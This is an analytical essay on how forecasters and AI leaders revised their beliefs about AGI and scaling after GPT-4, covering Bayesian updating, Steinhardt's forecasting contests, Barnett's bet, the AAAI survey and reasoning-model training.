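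| Claim from 2023 | Position in December 2026 | Main source of improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Long answers will almost always fail (LeCun) | Overturned | Reasoning training and checking with tools |
| Language alone gives no model of the physical world (LeCun) | Unresolved | Not applicable |
| Errors and invented facts will persist (Marcus) | Supported, though models can do much harder work | Several, including reasoning training and tools |
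| GPT-4 cannot reason (Arkoudas) | Too strong even for GPT-4, and not true of its successors | Reasoning training |
| Language models plan poorly (Kambhampati's group) | Supported for standard models without feedback | Agents that can test and revise their work |
| GPT-4 lacks humanlike abstraction (Mitchell's group) | Supported for GPT-4, but reasoning models score far higher | Reasoning training |

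Reasoning models still write one token at a time, so their success is direct evidence against LeCun's argument, but weaker evidence against the narrower claim that pretraining would not be enough. GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 VL, which did much worse on Mitchell's puzzles in 2025, were all newer than GPT-4 but had no reasoning training.

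## How much of the shift came from GPT-4's abilities, and how much from surprise?

Much of the shift came from surprise, which had often started before GPT-4. The people who left the fullest records had underestimated earlier models, or had accepted in theory that models would keep improving without really expecting to see it. GPT-4's abilities were new, but OpenAI had forecast some of them, and the model's MMLU score was only moderately above what the better forecasters had expected in July 2022.

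### When surprise is evidence

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which an observation should change a belief. Let S be the sufficiency claim, that scaling existing methods is enough to reach AGI. Let E be the observation that a model as capable as GPT-4 appeared in March 2023. In terms of odds, the rule is:

odds of S after E = odds of S before E × P(E if S is true) / P(E if S is false)

The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Suppose someone gives S a 20% chance, which is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25. They think E had a probability of 0.6 if S is true and 0.3 if S is false. The likelihood ratio is 2, so the odds double to 0.5, which is a probability of 33%. The table compares this person with two others who also start at 20%.

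| View of GPT-4 | Probability of E if S is true | Probability of E if S is false | Overall probability of E | Belief in S afterward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More likely if scaling suffices | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.36 | 33% |
| Expected either way | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 21% |
| Very surprising either way | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 20% |

The person in the last row might have expected a chip shortage to delay any such model until 2026. GPT-4 would greatly surprise them and might well shorten their timeline. But a chip shortage has nothing to do with whether scaling is enough, so their belief in S would not change.

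Surprise does limit how far a belief can rise. The ordinary form of Bayes' rule is:

P(S after E) = P(S) × P(E if S is true) / P(E)

No probability can be greater than 1, so replacing P(E if S is true) with 1 gives an upper limit:

P(S after E) ≤ P(S) / P(E)

Someone who was 90% sure that a model like GPT-4 would appear can raise their belief that scaling could reach AGI from 20% to 22% at most. To reach 60%, they must have given such a model no more than a one-in-three chance of appearing. A large increase therefore requires surprise, but surprise alone does not justify one, as the chip-shortage example shows.

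### Carlsmith on predictable alarm

In a May 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who worked for Open Philanthropy, described how many people become much more worried that AI will cause a catastrophe after trying a new model such as GPT-4. That makes sense if they had not expected AI to improve so fast. But people who can already predict that GPT-5 will alarm them should be more alarmed now. Carlsmith was writing about AI risk, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs about whether scaling is enough to reach AGI.

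He gave the example of someone who is 80% sure that a future model, GPT-6, will be "scary smart". They would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% if they saw such a model and at 10% otherwise, so their estimate today should be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%. But because GPT-6 is far away and hard to picture, they guess that seeing it would raise their estimate only to 20%, and they arrive at 18% overall. This mistake could cost them money. They would agree today to sell, for $30, a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe, with the sale to go ahead only if GPT-6 is scary smart, because they expect to value the ticket at $20 then. They will actually value it at $50.

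Carlsmith also argued that nobody should see more than a 1/x chance that their probability for something will later be x times as high, because their current probability should equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later. If someone at 1% saw a 20% chance of later reaching 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 2% to the average, twice their current probability.

He had broken this rule himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 5% and the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then at 65%. These figures implied that if such AI arrived, he would see only about an 8% chance of disaster. He soon realized he expected to be much more frightened than that, and more than doubled his estimate.

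Carlsmith explained such mistakes by distinguishing what he believed from what he felt. He knew about scaling laws and expected language models to improve quickly, so the models of early 2023 should not have surprised him much. Yet when he used one, he felt as if he had just learned that AI was the "real deal". In April 2023 he read a paper about 25 AI characters living in a simulated town and felt more inclined to believe he lived in a simulation, even though a friend had predicted such simulations months earlier and Carlsmith had agreed. In both cases he had learned almost nothing that he did not already believe.

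Feelings can also be wrong when an event is close. Someone with a phobia of flying should not raise their estimate of the chance of a crash just because they know they will panic on the plane. Carlsmith called it a matter of judgment when to trust future feelings, but about AI he generally trusted his future self, who would have seen more.

### When a predictable change is reasonable

Carlsmith did not claim that people should never be able to predict the direction in which their beliefs will move. He allowed several exceptions:

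- Someone who is 99% sure who won an election can expect the newspaper to make them certain. The small, likely rise balances a 1% chance of falling all the way to zero.
- A boat passenger sees an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead, and a 10% chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill. The risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign a mile ahead will say so. The passenger should expect to pass no sign and see the risk rise to 10%, although the waterfall will probably turn out to be small.
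- Someone planning a car trip that might be canceled should become slightly more worried about an accident as the departure approaches, and less worried as the drive nears its end.
- Someone whose old estimate was simply too low should say "oops" and correct it, however inconsistent that looks.

The person in the table who expected GPT-4 either way is in the same position as the newspaper reader. There is an 86% chance that such a model appears and their estimate rises from 20% to 21%, and a 14% chance that no such model appears and their estimate falls to 14%.

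The last exception is broad because almost any sudden change of mind could be described as correcting a mistake. An outsider therefore usually cannot tell whether someone broke Carlsmith's rule. He also warned that real people do not have a complete set of probabilities. The rule is more useful to the person who changed their mind. If GPT-4 was roughly what they expected and their probability still tripled, most of the change must have come from reconsidering old evidence.

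### What OpenAI predicted

OpenAI knew roughly how well GPT-4 would predict text before it finished training the model. Its engineers trained much smaller models by the same method, none with more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted this formula to the results:

L(C) = aC^b + c

L is the final loss, C is the amount of computation, and a, b and c are fitted constants. Since b is negative, the first term shrinks as computation grows, and c is the loss that would remain however large the model became. The engineers measured the loss on OpenAI's own code, which they had kept out of the training data. They made the forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without partial results, and it was very accurate. In the launch announcement, quoted in *AI 4 introducing GPT 4*, OpenAI called GPT-4 its first large model whose training performance it had predicted accurately.

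OpenAI also forecast a practical ability, solving the short programming problems in HumanEval. The pass rate on a problem is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. The engineers found that the average of −log(pass rate) over a set of problems fell roughly as a power of computation:

average of −log(pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

Here α and k are positive constants. If k is 0.1, a thousand times more computation halves the left side. A typical pass rate of 10% would then rise to 32%, and to 56% after another thousandfold increase. The curve is smooth even though the model goes from usually failing to usually succeeding.

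The engineers based this forecast on models that used at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computation. They left out the 15 hardest problems and divided the rest into six groups by difficulty. The published forecast for the third-easiest group was very accurate, and the forecasts for four other groups were almost as accurate. GPT-4 did worse than predicted on the easiest group.

Other abilities were harder to forecast. In one test, Hindsight Neglect, models must judge whether a bet was a good decision given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Among earlier models, larger ones had done worse on it than smaller ones. Anyone extrapolating from that trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but GPT-4 reversed it.

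These forecasts made GPT-4 less surprising to OpenAI than to everyone else. But even a good forecast of the model's loss and its ability to write short programs did not show how it would do on the bar exam or how useful people would find it.

Researchers have since become better at predicting test scores, but it is still difficult. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) notes that accuracy often follows a simple power law in controlled experiments, but that fine-tuning can change accuracy substantially without more pretraining. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that some tasks improve steadily with scale, some level off and some get worse. They trained a neural network to predict accuracy on 66 tasks, and its average error was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard curve.

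### Steinhardt's forecasting contests

Jacob Steinhardt, a professor at Berkeley, had started testing outside forecasters in 2021. He paid professionals on the platform Hypermind to predict the best score any AI system would reach on several benchmarks by 30 June of each of the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH. MATH is a set of problems from mathematics contests, and the best score on it at the time was 6.9%.

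Steinhardt (2022), in *AI forecasting one year in*, reported that the forecasters had badly underestimated progress on both. He thought most AI researchers would have done even worse. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for 2023, and *AI forecasting two years in* (Steinhardt, 2023) compared them with the results.

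| Benchmark and deadline | Forecast | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH, June 2022 | Hypermind: 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU, June 2022 | Hypermind: 57.1% | 68% |
| MATH, June 2023 | Steinhardt: 41% chance of a result this low or lower | 69.6%, by a fine-tuned GPT-4 |
| MMLU, June 2023 | Steinhardt: 66% chance of a result this low or lower | 86.4%, by GPT-4 |

Both 2022 results were in the far tails of the Hypermind forecasts. Part of the failure came from the website, which limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Timing also mattered, because Google announced Minerva, the model that set the MATH record, on the day of the deadline. The forecasters would have looked much better if it had come a day later. But Steinhardt had separately paid the forecasting team Samotsvety, which had no such limits, to predict the MATH score for 2026. The 2022 result was already higher than about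 three-quarters of the range they considered possible for that year.

The biggest surprise on these benchmarks therefore came in mid-2022, a few months after Metaculus forecasts had begun their steep fall and well before the public saw GPT-4. Steinhardt had learned from that surprise when he registered new forecasts on 17 July 2022, while GPT-4 was still in training. He gave an MMLU score of at least 86.4% about a one-in-three chance, and the Metaculus forecast was slightly better than his. By the limit derived above, GPT-4's score alone could at most have tripled the probability he gave the sufficiency claim. A smaller increase would be more reasonable, because GPT-4 could have reached that score even if the claim was false.

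Hypermind's forecasters had not learned as much. They submitted their 2023 predictions a month after Steinhardt published his, yet GPT-4's MMLU score was again far outside their range. One participant skipped the question because they had known the score for months before the public did. How surprising the score was therefore depended on the forecaster. Steinhardt was mildly surprised, while Hypermind's forecast had given such a score almost no chance.

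Steinhardt also checked why scores had risen. He concluded that MMLU scores had risen mainly because of general scaling, as he had expected. For MATH, he estimated that 11 points of the 18-point gain since his forecast came from GPT-4's size, its larger training set and a better balance between the two. Another 8 came from training it on step-by-step solutions, and GPT-4 lost 1 point because it had seen less mathematical text than Minerva. These are guesses, since OpenAI kept the details secret, but they suggest that scale was not the only cause.

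Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave probabilities of 9.3% and 7.2% to the MATH and MMLU results that AI systems later achieved, while experts gave 21.4% and 25%. Superforecasters put the chance of an AI gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at 2.3%, and experts put it at 8.6%. But forecasters who did better on short-term questions did not share any particular view of the long-term risks, so predicting next year's test scores well is weak evidence that someone is right about AGI.

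### Barnett's bet

Matthew Barnett's record shows his surprise month by month. In April 2022, an online post argued that there was more than a 30% chance that AI would become extremely dangerous within three to seven years. Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu thought this claim was strongly overstated and replied with a wager in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*. They listed seven milestones and bet that no more than one would occur by a given date.

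They staked $500 against $500 on the 1 January 2026 deadline, and $500 against $1,500 on the 1 January 2030 deadline. Barnett thought he would probably lose the 2030 bet, but at those odds he needed only a 25% chance of winning to break even. He later went through the milestones and found he had misjudged nearly all of them.

| Milestone | Barnett's later view |
|---|---|
| Over 80% on every MMLU subject | Scores were already on course for 90% within a few years |
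| A training run using 10^30 operations or $1 billion of hardware | The existing trend would lead there in about 3.5 years |
| Over 90% on MATH without a calculator | About 80% of the problems were routine |
| Over 80% on the hardest problems in APPS, a programming test | Incorrect programs could pass the test |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad | Perhaps easier than he had been told |
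| A robot that reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed | Still seemed a sound choice |
| Tesla's self-driving software making less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles | Human drivers do better than that |

He had started to see the problem in mid-2022, when Minerva set its record on MATH. He downloaded the problems for the first time and found many that an ordinary mathematics program could solve. He also noticed that the old record of 6.9% came from a version of GPT-2 far smaller than the best models available. He lowered his estimate of his chance of winning the 2026 bet to about 50%, but wrote that he had mainly learned that MATH was easy, not that language models were good at mathematics. His median date for AGI moved by only a few years.

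The larger change came in December 2022, soon after ChatGPT's release. In *Updating my AI timelines*, Barnett moved his median date for AI that would make the world economy grow by more than 30% a year from around 2070 to 2047. He had thought that language models would struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything that follows. Using ChatGPT and other models persuaded him that this barrier was much weaker than he had believed. But he attributed the change to "my own prior state of ignorance" rather than to any major new ability in GPT-3.5. He had gotten incoherent dialogue from earlier versions of GPT-3 because he was never good at prompting them.

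Barnett also had reasons that did not depend on GPT-4. He had built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, and he now thought companies might soon spend $10 billion to $100 billion on training. He also expected regulation to delay AI by 3 to 10 years instead of 20.

He conceded the bet on 16 March 2023, two days after GPT-4's release and almost three years before the first deadline. He doubted that GPT-4 had passed 80% in every MMLU subject, despite its high average, so he did not think he had already lost. But he thought he very probably would lose, and that winning on a technicality would not be interesting. Besiroglu conceded that December.

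After conceding, Barnett still gave 2047 as his median. Most of his change of mind had happened by December, and by January he was offering Caplan a bet on the optimistic side, although the date of his concession makes it look as if GPT-4 converted him. Over two years, his median for AI that scores very highly on college exams had moved from about 2030 to 2025, but he thought AI would take much longer to radically change human life, because of regulation, war and other delays.

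### Aaronson on being wrong

In a December 2023 blog post, *On being wrong about AI*, the theoretical computer scientist Scott Aaronson described an older mistake. He had said in a 2009 podcast that human-level AI might be thousands of years away. He considered this an expression of extreme uncertainty, and said that his "uncertainty was in the exponent". Taken literally, that phrase implies a substantial chance of an early date. If someone spreads their belief evenly over powers of ten between 10 and 10,000 years, a third of it falls within the first 100 years. But Aaronson had behaved as if nothing would change soon.

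He concluded that he had demanded proof only from people who predicted a dramatic change, not from those who expected things to stay the same. That habit makes almost any major advance look surprising. Still, he did not think anyone in 2009 had a sound basis for predicting what happened later, and he noted that even in 2023 no theory explained which abilities would appear at which scale.

Aaronson changed his mind during the pandemic, when GPT-3 was the model under discussion, so GPT-4 was not the cause. He later took a temporary position at OpenAI. In a reply to his post, Misha Belkin recalled that in 2010 learning theorists believed they understood their field reasonably well, and that their theory made such progress look impossible with any foreseeable method. This kind of surprise is more informative, because if a theory implies that a result is nearly impossible and the result occurs,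 the theory is probably wrong. But refuting a theory that predicted failure at GPT-4's level does not show how much further scaling can go.

### People who thought GPT-4 was on schedule, or late

Some enthusiasts for scaling were slightly disappointed. The day after the launch, Gwern wrote in the discussion of Robert_AIZI's summary that GPT-4 looked like the obvious successor someone might have predicted in May 2020, just after GPT-3, but not like what he would have predicted in February 2022, around when he thought its training had started. He wondered whether OpenAI had hidden a major advance or wasted time on a failed approach.

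Another participant pointed out that GPT-3 came one year after GPT-2, while GPT-4 came almost three years after GPT-3. If the two improvements were about equal, progress had slowed to a third of its earlier speed. The same person admitted that the answer depended on the measure, since bar exam scores alone would show a sudden acceleration. Robert_AIZI, who had written that progress was continuing without slowing, conceded that he had based this on how many years he felt were left until AGI.

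Gwern had little room to become more convinced. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 raises a 20% credence to 33%, but a 90% credence only to 95%. This is one reason GPT-4 had a bigger effect on people who had paid less attention to scaling.

Later measurements suggest that GPT-4 was close to the long-term trend. Epoch AI compared models using METR's measure, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-4 could handle tasks 36 times as long as GPT-3, and GPT-5 could handle tasks 25 times as long as GPT-4. Given the time between releases, both figures imply that task length doubled roughly every six or seven months. However, nobody had this trend line in March 2023, so it isn't evidence that people should have expected GPT-4.

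GPT-4 was also ahead of other companies' models at the time. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, GPT-4 led Epoch's combined index of test results for about a year, and no later model has held the lead for even four months. An outsider who judged the state of AI by other companies' models in early 2023 had good reason to be surprised by GPT-4, even if it only continued OpenAI's own trend.

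A model that arrives on schedule can still be informative if some people expected progress to stop. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) treats that year's progress, which was on or somewhat above trend, as evidence that AI had not leveled off soon after GPT-4. Carlsmith's boat passenger reasons the same way when the boat passes no sign.

### Does trying a model provide better evidence?

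Barnett's experience supports a common defense of people who changed their minds after using ChatGPT or GPT-4. Companies choose which results to publish and enthusiasts share the most impressive answers, but someone who types in their own question avoids both kinds of selection. Caplan's exam is a good example, because he wrote the questions, marked the answers and had said beforehand what he expected. Carlsmith added that some things are hard to grasp from a description. A soldier who was in a battle has a better idea of what a casualty means than a journalist who may know only the number.

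The defense is sound but incomplete, because using a model can also mislead. OpenAI said that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could be hard to tell apart in casual conversation, and that the difference appeared on more complex tasks. Someone amazed by only chatting with GPT-4 may have been reacting mostly to abilities that GPT-3.5 already had. That person would have learned about language models in general, but little about what the extra scale had added.

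Readers of Barnett's post disagreed about how much ChatGPT had improved on earlier models. One thought it merely revealed what a skilled user could already get out of GPT-3. Another reported that ChatGPT had no trouble with questions about causes that an earlier model had answered with nonsense about half the time. In one such question, two people throw rocks at the same window at the same time, and the model has to work out whether the window would still have broken if one of them had not thrown. A third reader later tried two questions of this kind on several models and found that older and newer versions often gave the same answers. These few informal tests could not settle whether the model had improved or people had become better at using it.

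### Counting the same evidence twice

Barnett had also seen almost everyone around him shorten their timelines, and he thought this justified a substantial change even after allowing for a bandwagon effect. He did not say how large an allowance he had made.

The size of the allowance for shared evidence matters. Suppose someone at 20% hears that five friends have become more confident in the sufficiency claim, each because of an observation with a likelihood ratio of 2. If the five observations are independent, the combined ratio is 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 32, and the listener should go to 89%. If all five friends are reacting to the same GPT-4 demonstration, the ratio is still 2, and the listener should go only to 33%. If the listener has already taken that demonstration into account, they should stay at 20%.

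Real cases fall in between, because people try different questions and have different expertise. Hinton, for instance, had shortened his forecast before GPT-4's release and drew partly on his own work on hardware, so his opinion was more independent than that of someone who had read about GPT-4 and about Hinton on the same day.

A comment on *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* warned that communities whose members trust one another are especially prone to this error. Each person shifts their view a little because others have shifted theirs, and the group grows more confident without learning anything new. One remedy is for people to report what they would believe if they ignored everyone else's opinion. *Broad timelines* tries to give probabilities closer to that personal view, but says it is hard to separate from other people's views after so many conversations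 with them.

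## Did people come to think scaling was enough, or only that AGI was nearer?

Most people came to think only that AGI was nearer. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind said language models still lacked something essential. In a survey published in 2025, about three-quarters of AI researchers thought scaling current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. A few prominent people were much more confident in scaling but did not always make clear what they expected developers to scale.

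### Three versions of the claim

The sufficiency claim refers to "existing methods", and people can mean different things by that.

- **Pretraining alone is enough.** A large enough model that only learns to predict the next token would reach AGI.
- **Known methods are enough.** AGI would come from scaling pretraining together with other methods researchers already have, such as reinforcement learning and the use of tools.
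- **AGI needs a new idea.** Existing methods would fall short at any scale people could afford, until somebody discovered something more.

Anyone who thinks pretraining alone is enough must also think known methods are enough. The view that AGI needs a new idea contradicts both.

A shorter timeline is compatible with all three. Someone who trusts pretraining might expect companies to buy chips faster than before. Someone who trusts known methods might see reinforcement learning improve. Someone who thinks an idea is missing might expect researchers to find it sooner, as Bengio did. Most people are also unsure which version is true, so their forecast is a weighted average:

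P(AGI by 2043) = P(known methods are enough) × P(AGI by 2043 if they are) + P(AGI needs a new idea) × P(AGI by 2043 if it does)

The table shows an invented forecaster before GPT-4 and two ways in which the same person could double their forecast.

| | Known methods are enough | AGI by 2043 if they are | AGI by 2043 if not | AGI by 2043 overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before GPT-4 | 20% | 60% | 10% | 20% |
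| Trusts scaling more | 60% | 60% | 10% | 40% |
| Expects the missing idea sooner | 20% | 60% | 35% | 40% |

The two revised forecasts are identical, so nobody could tell from the number alone whether this person had come to believe in scaling.

Someone could also believe that scaling might be enough without believing that AGI was near. In a comment on Aaronson's December 2023 post, a reader named Evgenii estimated that a model might need 100,000 to 10 million times as many parameters as GPT-4 to match the best people at any task. He expected better hardware, more data and better algorithms to provide the equivalent of a 100- to 10,000-fold increase within ten years. On these figures, scaling could work in principle but would still fall short of AGI by at least a factor of ten in 2033.

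### Altman's three statements

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, discussed the question at least three times in 2023. In a podcast interview six days after GPT-4's release, he said language models were part of the way to AGI but researchers also needed other very important things, and he expected one of these to be a big new idea. But he could also believe that a distant successor, GPT-10, would be AGI with only some very small new ideas.

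In April 2023, Sam Altman told an audience at MIT that "we're at the end of the era where it's gonna be these giant models". WIRED's *OpenAI’s CEO Says the Age of Giant AI Models Is Already Over* took this to mean that the strategy behind ChatGPT was "played out" and further progress would require new ideas. Altman's own words were less definite, since he added only that OpenAI would make its models better "in other ways". According to Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, he wanted to focus on increasing capability quickly, whether with fewer parameters or with several smaller models working together. The Decoder's *Large language models* adds that he thought parameter counts could still grow. He compared the contest over them to the 1990s race for faster computer chips, when buyers looked at clock speed instead of what a computer could do.

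A developer can scale a model without adding parameters, for example by training it on more text. The corrected Chinchilla formula predicts that training Chinchilla on ten times as much text would lower its loss from 1.974 to 1.931. Altman's "other ways" could mean more text, more reinforcement learning or an undiscovered method, so the April remark is too vague to place under any of the three versions. Cost may also have influenced him. Meyer notes that training GPT-4 reportedly cost $100 million.

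Altman's third statement was clearer. At Cambridge on 1 November (the date is from the Hermiston Herald's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says that ChatGPT is not the way*), a student asked him whether scaling language models further would lead to AGI. He replied, "I think we need another breakthrough," as quoted in The Decoder's *Sam Altman on AGI*. He doubted that a system could discover new physics by learning to imitate human behavior and text.

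Altman rejected pretraining alone at any realistic scale but did not rule it out in principle. He said that if developers pushed language models "super far", the missing abilities might emerge, though he did not expect this "within reason". He also set a very high standard, the discovery of new physics. Few people ever achieve this, and a system that could not might still match people at most intellectual tasks. He had switched from "AGI" to "superintelligence" when he gave the example.

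Skeptics welcomed Altman's remark. Gary Marcus translated it as "Deep learning is hitting a wall", and Yann LeCun took it to mean that scaling autoregressive models was giving diminishing returns. But Altman had told the same audience that the peak of the hill OpenAI was climbing was "still pretty far away". He expected language models to keep improving a great deal, but didn't expect them to be enough for AGI.

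### Sutskever, Amodei, Hassabis and Hofstadter

Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, was more confident. On Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in March 2023, he said he expected the current approach to go very far and warned against underestimating it. But he thought AGI would likely take a somewhat different form, probably one combining ideas from the field's past. His position is closer to the view that known methods are enough than to the view that pretraining alone is enough.

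Sutskever took a similar position at the October 2023 MIT panel that CBMM recorded. The chair asked whether GPT-4 or its successor would be able to state a new and interesting mathematical conjecture within five years. Sutskever replied, "Are you sure that the current model cannot do it?" He also said the brain is a neural network, which proves that a neural network can be as intelligent as a person. This is a good argument that neural networks have no fundamental limit below human intelligence, but it does not show that scaling the training methods of 2023 can reach that level. Sutskever allowed that AI might still borrow one, two or three big ideas from neuroscience.

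Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave one of the shortest timelines. He told Patel in August 2023 that within two or three years, a model might seem like a generally well-educated person in an hour of conversation. He expected scaling to keep working, although he said nobody really understood why it did. That milestone falls short of AGI, because a model that converses well may still be unable to do most jobs. The forecast also fits either version of the claim that scaling is enough, since such a chatbot could have had any amount of further training.

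Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind is the clearest example of someone who combined an early date with a belief that something was missing. In May 2023 he said that AGI might be only a few years away, perhaps within a decade. Yet he told the MIT panel that, besides their gaps in planning, accuracy and memory, current systems lacked the highest of what he called three levels of creativity:

1. Interpolation means producing a typical new example of something familiar, such as a new picture of a cat from many pictures of cats.
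2. Extrapolation means going beyond the examples, as AlphaGo did when it found new strategies in Go.
3. Invention means coming up with something like the game of Go itself, or cubism.

He thought AI could extrapolate but not yet invent. He expected later systems to be able to invent, because he saw nothing magical about invention, but said there was "something missing still".

Scaling had nevertheless surprised Aaronson. Five years earlier, he said, he would have been discussing whether AI needed a body or a simulated world to learn abstract concepts, but it turned out there was another way. He compared the text on the internet to the coal and oil that powered the Industrial Revolution, and Sutskever called this a great analogy. Fossil fuels can run out, and Aaronson reported that many of his academic colleagues expected language models to level off soon because the text would run out too.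 His timeline had shortened, and he took seriously the possibility that AI would transform civilization within a decade, but he said he did not know whether those colleagues were right.

Douglas Hofstadter, the cognitive scientist who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, changed his mind more painfully than anyone else here. In an interview that spread online in early July 2023, he said some of his core beliefs about the mind were collapsing. He had always thought machines could in principle match human intelligence, but had considered this too distant to worry about. He had also never expected deep thinking to come from a network whose signals travel in only one direction, as they do each time a language model produces a token.

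Hofstadter changed his mind about what simple networks could do and how soon machines might overtake people, but he did not say whether larger networks would be enough to reach AGI. The achievements that had shaken him also included chess and Go programs, which are not language models. His reversal is strong evidence that a thoughtful skeptic had badly underestimated AI, but almost no evidence about whether scaling is enough.

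| Speaker | Date in 2023 | Best fit |
|---|---|---|
| Altman | March | A new idea is probably necessary |
| Altman | April | Too vague |
| Sutskever | March | Known methods are probably enough |
| Hassabis | May and October | Something is missing, but AGI may arrive within a decade |
| Hofstadter | July | Too vague |
| Amodei | August | Either version of "scaling is enough" |
| Altman | November | A new idea is necessary, at any reasonable scale |
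| Aaronson | December | Undecided |

None of them clearly claimed that pretraining alone would be enough.

### The AAAI survey

The most direct survey evidence comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), which surveyed its community on the topics covered in a report by a panel of 24 researchers on the future of the field. According to the report's chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI.

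AAAI (2025) had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students. Two-thirds worked mainly in universities, and only 19% in corporate research. About 53% were in North America, 20% in Asia and 19% in Europe. Since companies had built all the leading language models, people with direct experience of scaling them, who also had the most money at stake, were probably a small minority of respondents.

The 76% may rest on far fewer than 475 answers, because respondents chose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly more than 55% chose reasoning, and 31% chose AI with a physical body. If AGI's share was in that range, between 150 and 260 people answered. That is still enough to show a clear majority of those who answered, but people with strong opinions about AGI may have been more likely to choose the topic.

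The report's introduction does not give the survey's dates. The panel worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025, and Smith (2025) announced the results on 7 March 2025 in *Report on the future of AI research*. Some respondents may therefore have answered before seeing a reasoning model, and others after using one for several months.

The phrase "current AI approaches" has at least three plausible meanings:

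- It could mean pretraining ever larger language models. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* reported the result this way, replacing "current AI approaches" with "large language models".
- It could mean everything the leading companies were doing at the time, including reinforcement learning and tools.
- It could mean all the techniques in use across AI, including older ones that work with explicit facts and rules.

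The third meaning matters because many AAAI members work on those older techniques, which researchers call symbolic AI. In the same survey, 61.8% of those who answered the questions on reasoning thought symbolic techniques would have to make up at least half of what human-level reasoning requires. One respondent with this view might call scaling "unlikely" to work because companies were mostly scaling neural networks, while another might disagree because symbolic techniques already exist.

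"Unlikely" is also vague. Suppose the 76% gave scaling an average chance of 15% and everyone else gave it 60%. The overall average would then be about 26%, which is far from a consensus that scaling cannot work. Researchers are also not reliable judges of AI's limits. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from April 2026, notes that experts have no track record on predicting AGI. As an example of disagreement, it cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040, while another quarter gave it only 30%.

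Even so, comparing the AAAI survey with others suggests that by 2023 many researchers had shortened their timelines while still expecting to need new ideas. In 2022, only 17% of language researchers agreed that scaling could solve practically any important problem in their field. By fall 2023, researchers in the AI Impacts surveys expected human-level machines 13 years earlier than before. If a new belief in scaling had caused most of that change, many more respondents to the AAAI survey should have shared it, but at most 24% declined to call scaling unlikely to succeed. The comparison is rough because the surveys covered different people and used different questions.

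### Do reasoning models count as scaling?

OpenAI released the first version of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. It kept most of the training method secret, but the Chinese company DeepSeek described a similar one in January 2025:

1. Developers start with a pretrained language model and a set of problems whose answers a program can check.
2. The model writes many attempts at each problem, including the intermediate steps.
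3. The program gives a reward to each attempt that ends in the right answer.
4. The training procedure changes the parameters to make successful attempts more likely, and the cycle repeats.

OpenAI's o1 may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI reported that the model's accuracy rose steadily with more reinforcement learning and with more time to work on each problem. On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics contest for strong high-school students, o1 solved 74% of the problems on average, compared with 12% for GPT-4o.

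There is a good case that training reasoning models with reinforcement learning is a form of scaling. A reasoning model is still a large neural network that generates one token at a time. Reinforcement learning is much older than GPT-4, and OpenAI had already used it to train chatbots on human feedback. The results improve predictably with more computation, as they do in pretraining, so developers had arguably just found something else to scale up.

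The method also depends on what the model learned in pretraining, because it can only reward successes that occur. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each try, and its tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 64 tries is:

P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^64

| Chance of success per try, p | Chance of at least one success in 64 tries |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 6% |
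| 1% | 47% |
| 5% | 96% |

A model that solves a problem 0.1% of the time will usually get no useful feedback on it, while one that solves it 5% of the time will almost always get some. If a larger pretrained model succeeds slightly more often at the start, it can learn much more from the same reinforcement learning. This would explain how scaling could be essential to reasoning models even though it did not produce them by itself.

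The case against starts with DeepSeek, which applied only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model and raised its AIME score from 15.6% to 71.0%. The model's parameter count and pretraining text stayed the same, so the Chinchilla formula cannot account for the gain. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what a person wrote, while this method rewards it for reaching a correct answer, including by steps no person has written down. Altman's complaint at Cambridge had been about imitating human text, so he could reasonably count reinforcement learning on checkable problems as the breakthrough he had asked for.

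Reasoning models clearly made pretraining alone less important in practice, because companies found a cheaper way to improve reasoning. They do not refute the claim that pretraining alone could reach AGI, since nobody has continued with it alone to see how far it would go. It is harder to judge whether reasoning models favor the view that known methods are enough or the view that AGI needs a new idea. Researchers in 2023 knew about both language models and reinforcement learning, but not how well the two would work together. Sutskever's guess that AGI would combine older ideas fits o1 well. Hassabis could also claim support, because he had said that language models needed better planning, and DeepMind had long used reinforcement learning to provide it.

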